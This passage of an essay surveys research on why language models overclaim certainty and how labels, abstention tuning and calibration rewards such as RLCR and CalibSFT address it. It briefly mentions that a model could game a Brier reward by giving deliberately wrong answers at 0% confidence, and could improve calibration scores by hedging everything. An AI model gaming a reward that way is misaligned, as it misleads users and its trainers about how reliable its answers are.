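Another approach is to infer the failures. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) treats published high-yield reactions as successes and all unreported ones as unknown. Its method, PAYN, then adds likely failures from the unknown group to the training data. PAYN significantly improved the models' predictions on complete datasets from which the researchers had removed results to imitate publication bias. This finding applies to real data only to the extent that the simulated bias resembles the real one. A reaction may be missing from the literature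 because nobody tried it, just as a question may have no replies because nobody saw it.

Lee warns that publishing every failure could do more harm than good. An experiment can fail because the method was bad, because the hypothesis was false, or for reasons nobody can determine. Lee proposes labeling failures accordingly and testing whether the labels help. In the test, models would forecast the results of clinical trials after reading about related successes, related failures, both, or both with the labels. Lee expects successes alone to make the forecasts worse and labeled failures to help most. The test puts the reports in the model's prompt, so even a clear result would not show whether the reports would help in pretraining.

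### Labels for source and certainty

A small amount of new text would have little effect if a developer simply mixed it into a corpus. Suppose 99% of replies come from forums, where 2.4% admit ignorance, and 1% come from a survey in which everyone had to respond and half admitted ignorance. The overall rate is then 2.9%. But if each document begins with a label for its source, the model can learn the two rates separately. The developer can then add the survey label to users' questions, so that the model responds as people do when they have to answer.

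Labels can therefore correct the selection only if the corpus contains some text without it. The model must also apply what it learned about boilers from forums when it responds under the survey label.

The earlier experiments with random strings and warning notices suggest that a model uses a label only if the label helps predict the text. Developers should therefore probably include text with both labels on each topic.

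A certainty label on a human document records how sure its author was, and a model that always writes under the label "certain" will sound like an expert even when it is guessing. Something has to choose the label based on what the model knows. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur, 2024) describes a 2022 system by Sabrina Mielke and colleagues that does this after training. A separate program estimates the chance that the answer is right, and the language model then words the answer to match. This addresses the overclaiming but not its cause, because the estimate comes from testing the model and not from what authors left out.

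### Teaching a model to say when it doesn't know

Fine-tuning for abstention follows the same principle. In R-Tuning, a method from 2023, developers first ask the model every question in the training set and compare its answers with the right ones. They then fine-tune it on the right answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. In a related method, developers add a token meaning "I don't know" to the model's vocabulary and continue pretraining on ordinary text. Wherever the model's first choice for the next token is wrong, they shift some of the target probability to the new token.

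Both methods ignore how sure the original author was. If an author knew a fact and the model doesn't, labeling the answer "sure" would teach the model to sound sure about things it doesn't know. If the author was unsure but the model knows the answer, labeling it "unsure" would teach the model to doubt correct answers. Either way, the model can't predict the label from its own state, so at best it can learn how often the label appears. This is why randomly placed labels failed in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

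Labels based on the model's own knowledge have to be made separately for each model. They can also go out of date during training if the model learns or forgets facts.

Chaudhry and colleagues used degrees of confidence instead of two categories. They worked with versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 as follows:

1. The model answers each question four times.
2. It judges whether each answer is true, and the probability it gives to "true" becomes its confidence.
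3. The researchers adjust these numbers using a small set of questions with known answers, so that answers given 30% confidence are right about 30% of the time.
4. They convert each number into a phrase such as "it is unlikely", based on a survey of how people interpret such phrases, and attach it to the answer.
5. They fine-tune the model on the results.

The fine-tuned models used these phrases with good calibration on new factual questions from the TriviaQA and AmbigQA datasets. Placing the phrase after the answer worked best, possibly because the model can then evaluate a specific answer instead of predicting how well it will do.

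The method didn't work for TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. The models' judgments of their own answers to its questions were poorly calibrated even after adjustment, so Chaudhry and colleagues left those questions out of the fine-tuning. A model that has learned a common mistake from its training text may be confident in it, and labels based on that confidence would reinforce the mistake.

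### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model's stated confidence as well as its answers. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $a$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

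The first term on the right doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the second is zero only when $q=p$. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Stating 50% or 90% raises it to 0.25, and stating 100% raises it to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if honest confidence gives the best expected score.

The Brier score alone would be a bad reward. A model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and saying that it has 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this with a method they call RLCR, which adds a point for a right answer:

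$$R=a-(q-a)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

If the model honestly states its chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p^2$, so an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average and a deliberately wrong one earns zero. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance of being right. This doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average when the model states that chance honestly, which is less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

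Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. These require information from more than one paragraph, and the researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of them. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets:

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
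|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward itself. When the researchers took the model trained for right answers and merely told it to analyze its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

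This method reduces overconfidence very effectively without changing the pretraining text. The reward compares the model's confidence directly with its results, so there is no need to identify why the base model was overconfident.

### Confidence values that models rarely use

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, which limits confidence training as well as abstention. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to math problems, even though many of their answers were wrong. Training one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) reduced its expected calibration error, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy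 was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They also proved a bound that explains why change is slow. If a model outputs one value with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the total gradient that shifts probability between values is at most $2\varepsilon$. For a model that outputs "95%" in 99 of 100 responses, the bound is 0.02, however wrong 95% may be. If the model were evenly split between two values, the gradient could be as large as 0.5.

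Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that response. On a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, right answers get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%, so the average target across all the responses is 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for each target, but it learns the reasoning only from correct ones. Across 16 tests, this improved calibration for five reinforcement-learning methods, with similar accuracy.

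The result supports part of the selective authorship hypothesis. If a corpus contains few expressions of low confidence, later training may have few of them to reinforce. But these models had already been through post-training, which could also have taught them to favor high values.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has a model state its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it answers. The reward compares the first number with the model's success rate over several attempts, and the second with whether that particular answer was right. On one set of math problems, this reduced ECE by 52.5% compared with the best single-number method, and accuracy stayed within 2.1 points of the best. The first number could be useful for abstention because it is available before the model commits to an answer.

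### What the remedies cost

A model that learns to abstain will sometimes decline questions it could have answered. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, "I don't know" labels eliminated about one right answer for every five wrong ones. A model trained with RLCR avoids this trade-off by always giving an answer with a numerical confidence score, which lets users decide how much confidence they need.

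Hedging everything is another risk. A model that lowers its confidence from 95% to 70% on every answer may get a better ECE without telling users which answers to doubt. Verbal hedges have a similar problem. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models' wording matches their internal uncertainty, measured by whether their answers agreed when the same question was repeated. Across 16 models the match was generally poor, and a generic instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly.

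They also found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can make the wording less faithful to the model's internal state. Suppose, for example, that a model always gives the same answer to each question of some type but is right only half the time. Saying "50%" would be calibrated, but it would not reflect the model's internal certainty. Prompting models to reflect on their confidence before wording an answer improved faithfulness by up to 61% without changing the models themselves.

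Developers can also edit the finished answer. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, estimate how confident an answer sounds, adjust that estimate using questions with known answers, and have a language model rewrite the answer with a suitable hedge. This improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of question used for the adjustment. The method changes only the wording, so the underlying model still gives the same wrong answers.

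The gains often shrink on new subjects. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the other datasets. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, ECE was 0.10 on math and 0.25 on other subjects. Fine-tuning the model on examples of uncertainty analysis before the math training reduced the 0.25 to 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy on the other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. Users may therefore get overconfident answers when they ask about subjects outside the training questions.

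### Does the original selection still matter?

One might object that post-training makes the origin of overclaiming irrelevant, because developers can test a model to find where it is wrong and train it to be less sure there, whatever its corpus lacked. The RLCR results largely support this for tone and stated confidence on questions with known answers. Weak transfer is a practical limit that broader training might overcome.

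The objection is less convincing for beliefs about the world, because a reward needs an answer key. Suppose a developer trains a model to forecast whether treatments work and uses published studies as the key. If 90% of published studies report success but only 45% of all the treatments tested work, the reward will be highest when the model's average confidence is 90%. The model will look perfectly calibrated against the key but will be overconfident by 45 percentage points across all the treatments tested.

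An answer key based on trial registries or Registered Reports would bring the average down to 45%. But a model that gives every treatment a 45% chance has an expected Brier score of about 0.25 and can't help anyone choose between treatments. If reports of failed trials let it separate treatments with a 90% chance from those with a 10% chance, its score would be 0.09. The reward can teach a model to express uncertainty about which treatments work, but the model needs evidence about failed treatments to distinguish them from effective ones.
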